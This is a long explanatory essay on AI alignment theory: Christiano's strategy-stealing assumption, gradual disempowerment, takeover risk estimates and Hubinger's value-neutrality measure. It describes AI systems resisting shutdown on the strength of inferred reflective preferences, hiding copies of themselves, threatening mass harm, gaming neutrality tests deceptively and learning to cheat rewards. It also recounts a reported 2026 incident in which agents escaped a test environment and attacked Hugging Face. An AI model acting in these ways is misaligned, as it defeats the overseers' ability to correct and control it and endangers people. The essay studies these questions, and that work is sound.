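Dai's main objection was that deferring to people makes an AI less able to compete with unaligned AI. People make mistakes about their own long-term interests. An AI that respects its users' short-term preferences will respect those mistakes too, and will do worse than one that works out what they ultimately want and plans for it directly. Unaligned AIs could exploit the mistakes. The users might also fail to see the value of a strategic location, or of a technology that takes twenty years to develop, until a rival had it.

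Christiano said that Dai had the wrong kind of preference in mind. He meant something more like "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it", or even "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than an instruction to start a car company because car companies are profitable. An AI can use all its foresight to follow the broader instructions.

Dai had read Christiano's earlier work, in which the examples were much narrower. There, an AI learned that its user was trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without causing new ones. Dai suspected that the vague phrase "short-term preferences" was switching between a narrow meaning and a broad one. The broad meaning makes the AI sound competitive, while the narrow one makes it sound safe, since a user can easily check whether it has arranged an appointment.

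Christiano replied that the narrow designs were only one step in a longer training process, which he calls iterated distillation and amplification. A person working with AI assistants makes better decisions than they could alone, a new AI learns to make decisions of that quality, and the process repeats with the new AI as the assistant. The final system would judge the value of resources with all the knowledge that an unaligned AI has. He also explained that by "preferences" he meant preferences *on reflection*, roughly what users would want if they could think the matter through. Otherwise, he argued, it would make no sense for the AI to respect a user's preference to stay in control, because users often can't tell whether they are in control.

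A commenter called riceissa, who was also confused, listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean and asked Christiano to choose.

| Issue | "Short" | "Long" | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | what happens soon | what happens in the distant future | short |
| What the AI evaluates | its next action | progress towards an open-ended goal | short |
| Reflection | what the user thinks now | what the user would think after long reflection | long |
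| Search | the AI sees only obvious consequences | the AI finds surprising ones | a separate matter of how capable the AI is |
| Target | whatever the user wants, as such | the particular things that the user in fact wants | could be either |
| Explanation | the user can understand the reasons unaided | the user can check the plan only with help from AI | not part of the definition |

The first answer seems to conflict with the third. The researcher Abram Demski objected that most of us like the taste of sweets and avoid them only because of their long-term effects, so an AI that served our short-term preferences on reflection would feed us sweets. Christiano replied that he had meant preferences about the near future, and users rank near-term events partly by what they lead to. A user who cares about being healthy in thirty years prefers not to eat the sweets today. Similarly, a user with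 long-term plans prefers to have more money and better information by next year, even if they can't yet say what the plans are.

This version of deference can probably keep up with a long-term planner, because the AI no longer has to wait for its users to understand its strategy. But it shifts a lot of judgement from the users to the AI. As riceissa pointed out, people often change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that serves their reflective preferences may well displease them now. Christiano thought users should still prefer an AI that satisfied their actual preferences over any other, and that idealised reflection was the best available way to capture those preferences.

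Dai noted that an AI that followed its user's reflective preferences might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. It would then resist the user's physical attempt to turn it off, so it would not be corrigible in the original sense.

Christiano accepted that designers might want to make the AI always accept shutdown as a safeguard, even if users wouldn't want this on reflection. But he also expected an AI that understood people well enough to follow this discussion to be right, on average, when it decided not to accept correction. An AI could be right on average and still refuse shutdown when people most needed the switch to work. If it refused a thousand times and was right 990 times, the other ten would include those cases.

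Dai added that the AI would have to start from an accurate picture of the right person and correctly predict what that person would conclude on reflection. An AI might learn that its user wants an off-switch today, then wrongly conclude that a wiser version of the user would not. Christiano agreed that the AI would still have to be *trying* to do the right thing, and said that failing to ensure this seemed to be the main way people would fail.

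Christiano argued that if users expect their rivals' resources to be more useful than their own, an AI that does what its users want will start gathering the same resources. Dai ended the exchange by replying that knowing this may not help, and used chess as an example. Someone playing against a superhuman program can see that it keeps getting better positions, but can't catch up by telling their own program how to play. They have to hand over every move to a program that plays directly to win.

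Letting a program choose the moves is a smaller concession in chess than it would be elsewhere, because the player knows exactly what winning means and can see at the end whether the program has won. Users who let an AI gain influence for them would have a much vaguer aim, and the work might take decades. They would need some way to tell, long before the end, whether they could still decide what happened to the companies, technologies and alliances it had acquired.

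## When does matching an unaligned AI's influence fail?

People benefit from deciding later how to use influence only if their AI has gained a fair share of it. Christiano set out the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019 and listed eleven ways it could fail. He concluded that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough that researchers can act as if it were and then study the exceptions. One reader who reviewed the post found the exceptions more persuasive than his conclusion.

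### When nobody has an aligned AI

Christiano considers alignment failure the most important exception. If every highly capable AI tried to make paperclips, building one would be a good plan for someone who wanted paperclips, but people with other goals couldn't adapt that plan. Taylor's 99 human groups keep up with the unaligned AI only because she assumes they can act as effectively as it does.

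Companies and governments can cause a similar problem. Large organisations might work much better when they pursue targets such as profit than when they pursue subtler goals. More influence would then serve those targets, even if each organisation's AI did exactly what the organisation asked. Christiano thought this was a real problem, but a smaller one than AI alignment, because institutions are currently much worse at pursuing goals of their own than the people in them are.

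### People as a weak point

An aligned AI has to keep its users alive, if only so that they can work out what they want and tell it. An AI that cares only about paperclips could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that people rely on. It would be vulnerable too, since machines depend on complex infrastructure. In an extreme case, an aligned AI could put people in cold storage and revive them when the danger had passed. Christiano thought this would work but would almost certainly never be necessary.

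An opponent can also manipulate users instead of killing them. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its user wants, anyone who can manipulate the user can redirect the AI. Users could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but most people would find that much harder to accept than staying away from a plague.

Persuasion may also favour some values over others. In Christiano's example, it is easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to pursue something more subtle. Supporters of the simpler goal can gain influence by recruiting, and their opponents can't do the same. He thought this more important than either of the previous two problems, partly because it matters even before anyone has powerful AI. But he had mixed feelings, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. He would be much more worried about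 an argument found by a computer search for whatever words would convert people.

### Spending now or investing for later

People want many things besides influence over the distant future. Suppose that an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and invests all of it, while people hold 99% and invest a tenth of that. The AI's share of the invested resources is

$$\frac{1}{1+0.1\times 99}=\frac{1}{10.9}\approx 9.2\%$$

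If the AI had started with 10%, the same calculation would give it 53%.

Christiano expected this to be a one-time advantage, and suggested that a majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time if people put their tenth aside and let it grow, because they then keep about 91% of the invested total for as long as everyone earns the same return. But the advantage grows if people keep spending part of what their investments earn. Suppose that all investments earn 10% a year, and that people invest all of their 99% at the start but spend half of each year's earnings, while the AI spends nothing. People's share of the total falls to about 91% after 50 years and to slightly less than half after 100.

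Christiano doubted that such effects would matter much overall, since most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, though he wasn't confident. In the comments he added a related failure, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Threats and gambles

Suppose a group with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, and the group carries out its threat with probability p, the majority keeps 99(1 − p)% on average. Refusing is better only if p is below about 49%.

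The majority can't copy this strategy, because ninety-nine groups can't each have half of the world and a group that already owns nearly everything has far more to lose. The minority risks 1% to gain another 49%, so its threat is worth making if the majority has more than a 2% chance of giving in. If the majority made the same threat to get the last 1%, it would risk 99% to gain 1% and would need a more than 99% chance of success. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover either threat because it assumes that the shares add up to a fixed total, whereas here one player can reduce the total to zero.

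Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem is, but he could imagine it being a big one. The majority could adopt a firm policy of never giving in to threats, which would remove the minority's reason for making them. But if even one group didn't believe in the policy, or didn't care, the majority could lose everything.

Agents that don't mind if the world ends can also take risks that others can't. For example, a technology might double its user's resources but carry a 1% chance of destroying everything with each use. An AI that starts with 1% of all resources and uses the technology ten times has a 90% chance of avoiding destruction, and will then own about 91% of all resources if nobody else's have grown. If each of the 99 human groups used the technology just once to keep up, the world would have about a 37% chance of surviving their attempts.

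Christiano thought that recklessness probably wasn't a big deal. He considered deliberate destruction the greater danger because it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident, and enough people would try, even though they are few. He noted that this depends on the technology available and could change.

### Coordination and changing values

Groups with clearly defined goals may find it easier to work together. An AI with the goal of making paperclips and another with the goal of making staples could agree on an exact compromise and pursue it jointly. People who don't yet know what they want have to set up some kind of government to decide how to use their shared resources. If many unaligned AIs formed an efficient coalition, human groups might not be able to form coalitions that worked as well. Christiano thought people already had reasonable ways of coordinating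 and didn't expect this to be a big problem.

A July 2026 incident provides some evidence of how well AI agents can coordinate. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, dividing the work. But all the agents came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AIs with conflicting goals would cooperate.

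Values also change from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make his descendants carry them out. Christiano called this the most important way in which strategy-stealing has failed historically, but he was perhaps a tenth as worried about it as about other ways values could drift. Our own values are the result of many such handovers, and later generations may be wiser than we are. He also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional. He worried somewhat more about stranger changes, such as those that might follow from genetic engineering.

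He also listed the possibility that many civilisations like ours exist inside computer simulations, and that influencing the results of those simulations could matter. He gave this little weight because it doesn't obviously break the assumption.

### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Christiano's general reply to these problems is that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. Stopping the minority is a much better response to threats and gambles than copying it. For example, if a small group starts to build a doomsday device, the rest of the world can confiscate the parts.

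The reply is strongest when defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Suppose a group with 1% of the world's resources can use them all to attack any one of 100 cities, and protecting a city takes as many resources as attacking it. The majority would need 100% of the world's resources to protect every city, but it has only 99%. If protecting a city took a tenth as much, the majority would need only 10%.

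Attacking and defending can require different skills and technology, so a majority with more of both may still not be safe. Someone breaking into a computer needs to find only one flaw in its operating system, while the defender may have to prove mathematically that whole classes of flaws are absent. Making a lethal virus and protecting everyone from it are also very different problems.

The majority could avoid defending every city by disabling the attacker first, but only if it knows the attacker exists. One reader of Christiano's post imagined an AI, or a group using one, that controlled only 0.25% of the world's resources and stayed hidden until it was ready to kill nearly everyone in a single strike. Another reader replied that Christiano's list already covered such cases, and that the assumption says only that people have *some* equally good strategy available, not that they should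 wait and imitate their opponent. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't make the assumption true here, because the closest human equivalent to a surprise attack would be to strike first, and people can't strike an opponent they haven't found.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* separates the problem of secrecy from that of ability, using the example of a hedge fund that starts with 90% of the wealth and hopes to keep that share by copying a competitor. The competitor may hide its trades, or its methods may be too difficult for the larger fund to understand. The larger fund may also know exactly what to do but be unable to do it. For example, an AI might respond to events in a thousandth of a second, which is too fast for people to copy even if they know how it responds.

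An AI may be difficult to stop even after people discover it. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman told Patel that AIs could threaten mutual destruction with biological weapons, or spread "seed" AIs that people could never completely exterminate. Suppose an AI hides 1,000 copies of itself, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one. On average they will miss ten, and if the copies are hidden independently, the chance of finding them all is only about 1 in 23,000. A majority that controls nearly all the world's computers may still be able to keep the survivors weak, but it will have to continue searching for them.

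### What does "strategy-stealing" mean?

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the phrase "strategy-stealing". *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) points out that the original game-theory argument is about two players who take turns in a symmetric game, whereas Christiano describes many groups acting at once. Taylor's results are a better fit, but according to the post, their conditions are too narrow to justify Christiano's more general claim. Other researchers use the phrase to describe whether a single AI is equally good at pursuing all the different goals that people might give it.

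According to the post, making the assumption true would be basically impossible in practice because it would require solving so many other problems first, but the idea is still useful for thinking about competition. Success often depends on controlling one resource, and when it is obvious how to get more of that resource, nobody needs to steal a strategy.

A commenter thought the post conflated several questions. If people with aligned AIs start with half of the relevant resources and can do everything the unaligned AIs can, it seems plausible that they will end up with about half of the long-term future. Many of the post's objections show only that people can't do everything the unaligned AIs can, as Christiano had already said. Others describe situations where the assumption makes no difference, such as when one AI is far ahead of all the others or when every AI is unaligned.

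The commenter was still harsher than the post about the assumption, calling it more or less totally false and not worth researchers' time. The commenter and the post agree on most of the exceptions but disagree about how much of the assumption remains after allowing for them. The assumption seems reasonable for gathering money and most other resources that people can own under a working legal system. It is much less reasonable when one side is willing to destroy what the other needs.

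### Losing influence without a takeover

All of these conflicts involve an opponent that people could try to stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence without such an opponent. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

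In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money because companies need their work. If AI can do the same work for less, companies will stop paying people to do it. Households will then have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make things for them. A company that refuses to replace its staff with AI will tend to lose business to one that does.

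Something similar could happen to governments, which need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would depend on its citizens even less, and its police would no longer include people who might refuse an order. Culture has also relied on people to spread it. An ideology that killed all its followers would die out, but this limit disappears if AIs can spread the ideology among themselves.

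Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever while the economy is increasingly directed towards other things. If a family's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, its share of the economy falls to a fiftieth of what it was. In the absolute kind, people can no longer afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

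Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and shared the money, people would become dependent on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Stronger democratic controls might help, but voters could still be manipulated by AI-generated culture. Rules that keep people in important jobs would give up some of AI's benefits, so companies would have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopted them might fall behind those that didn't.

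Aligning each AI with its user doesn't solve this problem. A company's AI can do exactly what the company wants, including replacing its workers, without anyone planning to seize power. Christiano's reply that a majority can stop a minority is hard to apply here, since the majority may be buying these companies' cheaper products. His view that institutions are weaker than people also looks less convincing if much of that weakness comes from needing human staff.

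Strategy-stealing could still help. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, giving people AI delegates that would represent their interests faithfully and keep up with the competition. This is close to what Christiano had in mind. But a delegate can't invest on behalf of someone who has no savings and no longer earns a wage. People who do own capital may not be safe either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

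Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main cause of social change and leave out organised resistance. The scenarios include many feedback loops that speed up the loss of influence and none that slow it down. Jedlička compares the situation to a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Expectations about AI could change events in the same way, and people who expect to lose their influence may act before they lose it.

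This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would happen. Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people might fail to coordinate, and they believe intervention is still possible. Resistance also depends on the influence people are losing. A strike works because an employer needs its workers, and it will work less well if AI can replace them the next day. Resistance therefore has a much better chance if it starts early.

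### Christiano's view in November 2026

Gradual disempowerment and a takeover could be parts of the same process. In an earlier talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely danger was more a world in which very few people understand the most important domains than a scheming AI that outmanoeuvres people. By 2026 he expected AI development to become one of those domains. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his prediction that people will soon have to rely on AIs to check other AIs, even though AIs can conceal what they are doing.

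Christiano has become much more worried about how soon a takeover could happen. In 2021 he told AXRP that he expected AI misalignment to reduce humanity's potential by 10–20% on average, including the chance that nothing would go wrong. In the first of his Hinton Lectures, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defined a takeover as AIs pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with even the US president as powerless against them as an ordinary person is against the US military.

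He put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hoped the real risk was much lower, because he didn't expect them to do that, but he still considered it exceptionally high. He stressed that he had no quantitative model and that any number was a personal judgement. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that in November he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These figures are too rough to show exactly how far his estimate had moved, but Infobae also reports that he had raised the probability of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from a half to about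 two thirds in two months.

His reasons bear on the two most important parts of his 2019 argument. Training still tends to produce models that optimise for high scores, and when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. So people can't yet count on having the aligned AIs that strategy-stealing requires.

He also worried that people might not be able to stop a dangerous AI once they had built it. On the podcast, he put the chance of developers building superintelligence within a year, if they didn't slow down, at about one in three. If a developer then paused because its model seemed dangerous, someone might steal the model or the methods for building it. Zvi points out that the developer would then be in a close race with a rival even less able to proceed safely, and could no longer end the danger by switching off its own copy.

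## Can attainable utility show whether an AI serves all goals equally well?

An AI that does what its users want may still be much better at pursuing some of their goals than others. Hubinger gives the example of Google building an AI that tries to do whatever its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells it to do. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at improving the world, he may give it a lot of flexible influence for making money and not realise that his other aims will lose out in the long run. Even if he does, he may feel forced to go ahead because Google's competitors use similar systems.

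This AI is aligned in Christiano's sense, but it is not value-neutral. Hubinger calls an optimisation procedure value-neutral if it doesn't favour any goal in a given set over the others. The optimisation procedure is the part of an AI that works out how to achieve a goal, for example by predicting the result of each action and choosing the best. If people with many different goals each hold a share of the world's resources, and all of them receive the same value-neutral procedure, their shares should stay the same.

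Hubinger acknowledged that he had used "strategy-stealing" both in Christiano's sense and for this property of a single AI. He expects most early advanced AIs to be aligned to the same degree, because copying a design is easier than inventing a new one. If so, the two senses largely coincide.

### The average and the spread

*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* adapts the mathematics of AUP to measure how far a procedure is from being neutral. Let Y be a set of goals, and let f(y) be the policy that the procedure f produces when its goal is y. V_y is the expected discounted reward that a policy earns for goal y, and ∅ is the policy of doing nothing. The measure is

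$$\mathrm{neutrality}(f,Y)=\mathrm{stdev}\big\{V_y(f(y))-V_y(\varnothing)\;:\;y\in Y\big\}$$

We run the same procedure on each goal in turn, record how much the goal gains compared with doing nothing, and take the standard deviation of the gains. Despite the name, a lower number means a more neutral procedure. Apart from its scaling, the AUP penalty is the average size of the changes. The table compares the two calculations.

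| Gains for three goals | Average absolute change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 9, 5, 1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 5, 5, −5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the gains differ from their average by 4, 0 and −4. The squares of these differences average 10.7, and the square root of that is 3.3. The third row shows why the new measure needs signed changes. Hubinger originally kept AUP's absolute value signs, which would have made a procedure that helps two goals and harms the third look perfectly neutral. Turner pointed out the mistake. The procedure in the last row is useless but also neutral, so the measure doesn't show how capable an AI is.

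The two calculations also treat skill differently. AUP's Q-values assume optimal action, so an AI that is very good at making money and very bad at everything else would look equally good at both. Hubinger's measure uses the policy that the procedure actually produces, so it can detect the gap in skill.

The two calculations can also give different answers about which action is more worrying. Take the robot from the earlier room, with three goals: reaching the doorway, keeping the vase whole and having the vase in pieces. Smashing the vase changes its attainable utilities by 0.9, −10 and 1. Disabling the off-switch just before the operator presses it changes them by 8.1, 10 and 9. The average absolute change is 4.0 for the vase and 9.0 for the switch, so AUP penalises disabling the switch more. The standard deviation ranks them the other way, at 5.2 for the vase and 0.8 for the switch. One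 reader of Hubinger's post made the general point that avoiding shutdown is good for almost all goals, so it hardly shows up in the standard deviation.

This matters because Hubinger hoped to use neutrality as a shortcut in overseeing AI. Some strategies that an AI needs to stay competitive may be hard to justify to an overseer. He suggested that the AI could pursue such a strategy without the normal evaluation if it can demonstrate that the strategy is value-neutral. On the three goals above, disabling the off-switch comes close to qualifying. The safety of the shortcut therefore depends on a separate check in Hubinger's plan that the AI's *objective* is acceptable, for instance that it is corrigible.

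### Measuring optimisation power in bits

Like the AUP penalty, the standard deviation depends on the units of each goal's rewards. Multiplying the third goal's rewards by ten turns gains of 5, 5 and 5 into 5, 5 and 50, which makes a neutral procedure look biased. Hubinger assumes in the 2019 formula that the goals are already on a common scale.

In 2020 he proposed a scale based on how hard it would be to do equally well by luck. It builds on an older idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's and works as follows:

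1. Choose a goal, and a probability distribution over the actions or plans available.
2. Rank the plans by how well they serve the goal.
3. Imagine a simple system, called a quantilizer, that picks at random from the top fraction q of this ranking.
4. Find the largest q at which the quantilizer does at least as well as the AI. (Hubinger wrote "smallest", but a smaller fraction generally does better still, so the definition needs the largest.)
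5. The AI's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ q, measured in bits.

Each bit of optimisation power halves the set of plans under consideration. An AI that does as well as a random pick from the top 10% of plans has 3.3 bits, and one that does as well as a random pick from the top 0.1% has about 10. Picking from the top 10% is roughly like drawing ten plans at random and keeping the best, so picking from the top 0.1% is roughly like keeping the best of a thousand.

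The table applies this to Pichai's AI, with invented numbers.

| Goal | Gain over doing nothing | AI matches a random pick from the top… | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google makes money | 9 | 0.1% | 10 bits |
| His family is safe | 1 | 0.1% | 10 bits |
| The world is in good shape | 5 | 10% | 3.3 bits |

The AI neglects the state of the world, where it gains 5 but could have done far better. It gains less for his family, but they were already fairly safe, and it has found one of the best plans for making them safer. The gains alone are therefore a poor guide to which goal the AI neglects. Hubinger calls a system compatible with strategy-stealing if its optimisation power varies little across the goals that people might want it to pursue. Here the standard deviation of that power is about 3.1 bits.

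The definition also applies to training methods. A developer could train a separate model for each goal, measure each model's optimisation power for its own goal, and take the standard deviation of the results.

The choice of distribution in the first step makes a big difference. Hubinger suggested a universal prior, which gives more weight to plans that a short computer program can describe. A reader replied that complex goals would then need a correction. Suppose one goal takes 20 bits to describe and another takes 100. A program that pursues a goal well usually has to contain a description of it, so good programs for the second goal are rarer by a factor of roughly 2⁸⁰. An AI that was equally good at both would score about 80 bits more on the complex one. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for the length of a goal's description. Another reader noted that a universal prior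 can treat a plan as simple even if it is trillions of pages long. If somebody in a very simple universe writes the plan down in a prominent place, a short program can point to it.

### Impossible goals, missing goals and hidden ones

Some goals can't be advanced. A commenter on the 2019 proposal gave the example of perpetual motion machines. If the set of goals includes making paperclips and perpetual motion machines, every capable procedure will help with the first and not the second, so it will look biased. The commenter thought some kind of normalisation might fix this but didn't know which.

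Measuring in bits doesn't fix it either. No plan produces a perpetual motion machine, so on that goal the AI does no better than a random pick from all the plans and scores 0 bits. Very easy goals also score low: if 90% of plans leave a vase whole, even a perfect AI scores only 0.15 bits for keeping it whole, compared with perhaps 10 for making money. Hubinger proposes requiring that a more selective quantilizer always do strictly better, which leaves such goals out of the set. But this also excludes some very important goals that many plans fully achieve, such as leaving an off-switch working.

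Like a power score, the result depends on which goals somebody thought to include. If we add being switched off to the robot's three goals, the standard deviation for disabling the switch rises from 0.8 to 8.3. The figure for smashing the vase falls slightly, to 4.5, so the ranking of the two actions reverses. Hubinger listed removing the need for a complete set of goals as future work. He also noted that the measure requires evaluating an AI's whole policy in the situations it will face after release, which nobody can sample in advance.

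A deeper objection is that an AI may not divide into a goal and an optimiser. One commenter called this the main point of disagreement with Hubinger, and also doubted that "value-neutral" means much without specifying the environment. In a world with plenty of steel but little trust, a neutral planner will still make more progress on paperclips than on friendship. Another reader suggested that the part of an AI that pursues a goal may only learn what matters for that goal. For instance, a chess program contains a lot of knowledge about chess, but changing its objective would not enable it to run a hospital.

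Hubinger accepted that some procedures work better for some values, but he didn't think this was a very serious problem. He wanted designers to avoid the clearest cases. One is an optimiser that works only for goals that are easy to specify. Another is an optimiser that achieves its goal by training a second agent, which might learn to pursue a simple substitute for the goal.

A deceptive model with goals of its own could also try to game the test by behaving neutrally during it and differently afterwards. Hubinger replied that the measure applies to the algorithm inside the model, not to its output. But he conceded that a model could still game the test if it cares about what happens afterwards, so developers would need some guarantee that it doesn't. Current methods can't recover an optimisation procedure from a large network, and developers who have to rely on behaviour instead could be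 deceived this way.

One commenter asked why we couldn't tell the AI not to pursue the goals it understands too hard until it understands the others. This seems a sensible instruction for an AI that knows which goals it is bad at. But it would cost Google money, and competition was one reason Pichai might hand over the influence.

### Models trained on answers that a program can check

Hubinger regarded his formula as a starting point and left experiments with it to future work. But he also claimed in 2020 that training methods produce AIs that are much better at goals that are easy to measure, and others have since been able to test that claim.

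Developers now train many models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model gets a reward when a program confirms that its answer is right, for instance by comparing it with a known solution to a maths problem. No program can confirm that advice is good, so for open-ended requests developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer.

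Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Where and What to Reward?*, using the same learning algorithm for each. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 maths problems with an automatic checker. They trained another on 5,000 chat requests with a reward model, without giving it any correct answers. The table shows their scores on tests of maths (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). The conversation scores are the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's response to another model's.

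| Test | Before training | Maths with a checker | Chat with a reward model | Checker's gain as a share of the reward model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 108% |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 103% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |

These results illustrate the problem with units. Training on maths raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points and the MATH500 score by only 8.2, but these gains aren't directly comparable, because the original model could already solve most of the maths problems and lost nearly all of the AlpacaEval comparisons. The last column instead shows how much of the available improvement the checker delivered, measured against the other copy. On that scale, the maths-trained copy got all of the available improvement in maths and programming, and about half to two thirds of it in conversation.

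The gap is fairly robust. A model from another group, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. With a base model twice as large, the maths-trained copy scored 35.6 and the chat-trained copy 63.6. A second AI judge gave all the models lower scores but still rated the chat-trained copy higher, by 21.9 to 8.9. Adjusting the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting didn't remove the difference.

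However, the checker was only part of the cause. When Yin and colleagues kept the maths problems but replaced the checker with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 29.9 to 34.3. A larger gain required both a reward for good conversation and practice at it. Training on half maths and half chat, all scored by the reward model, brought the score to 54.0 and kept almost all of the gain in maths. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a more neutral training method, since serving one kind of goal better didn't require giving up much of the other.

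Earlier results are similar, though they come from less careful comparisons. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models to reason at length before answering everyday requests, with a reward model scoring the answers. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.8 on four tests of chat and creative writing. A Llama model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained to reason mainly about maths and similar subjects, averaged 19.9. The two models differed in much more than their reward, so the 27-point gap probably overstates the reward's effect. The strongest maths-trained model in the comparison scored 37.4.

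Developers can also try to make open-ended tasks checkable. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes turning them into multiple-choice questions, so that a program can mark the model's choice. On seven open-ended benchmarks, training this way beat training with a reward model by an average of 2.6 points for one base model and 3.29 for another. The method still relies on human judgement, because somebody has to decide which choice is right.

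All of these studies are limited because a high win rate shows only that an AI judge likes a model's answers, and a reward model trained on people's preferences is well suited to producing answers that judges like. Pichai's wish for the world to be in good shape is far harder to measure than the quality of a chat response. If training already favours maths over chat, it could well favour both over goals like his, but these benchmarks can't show this.

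### The same work under two standards

Software allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can check the same piece of work with both an automatic test and a human expert. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four people who maintain open-source software reviewed 296 code changes written by AI, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

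The reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. The reviewers also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' scores were about 24 points lower with human reviewers than with automatic tests.

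The gap may also be growing. Scores from human reviewers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, but METR considers this weak evidence. When it counted only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The models had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

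### Is checking really the cause?

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that AI will solve tasks sooner if their solutions are easy to verify, because a network learns most when it can take many training steps that each carry a clear signal. He adds that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, and that a benchmark that wasn't would struggle to become popular. This supports his argument but makes it hard to test, because we have the least data about the tasks on which we would expect AI to be weakest.

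Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has the same difficulty. On three of four measures, models trained to reason have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to verify. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, uses machine-learning problems that a program can also score, but it gives a model only five attempts at each and no outside tools. This suggests that it matters whether the model can check its work as it goes, not only whether the developer can check it during training.

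Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) supports this reading. It estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI's chance of completing it falls to half. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the limit was about 20 times as long as for METR's usual set of tasks, rather than the expected 4. On such tasks, an AI can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until the tests pass. Redwood Research estimates that performance drops most between tasks the AI can check itself and tasks that only its developers can readily check. The further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check seemed much smaller. The estimate relies heavily on one researcher's experience, which also suggested that AIs' taste and judgement were improving considerably more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

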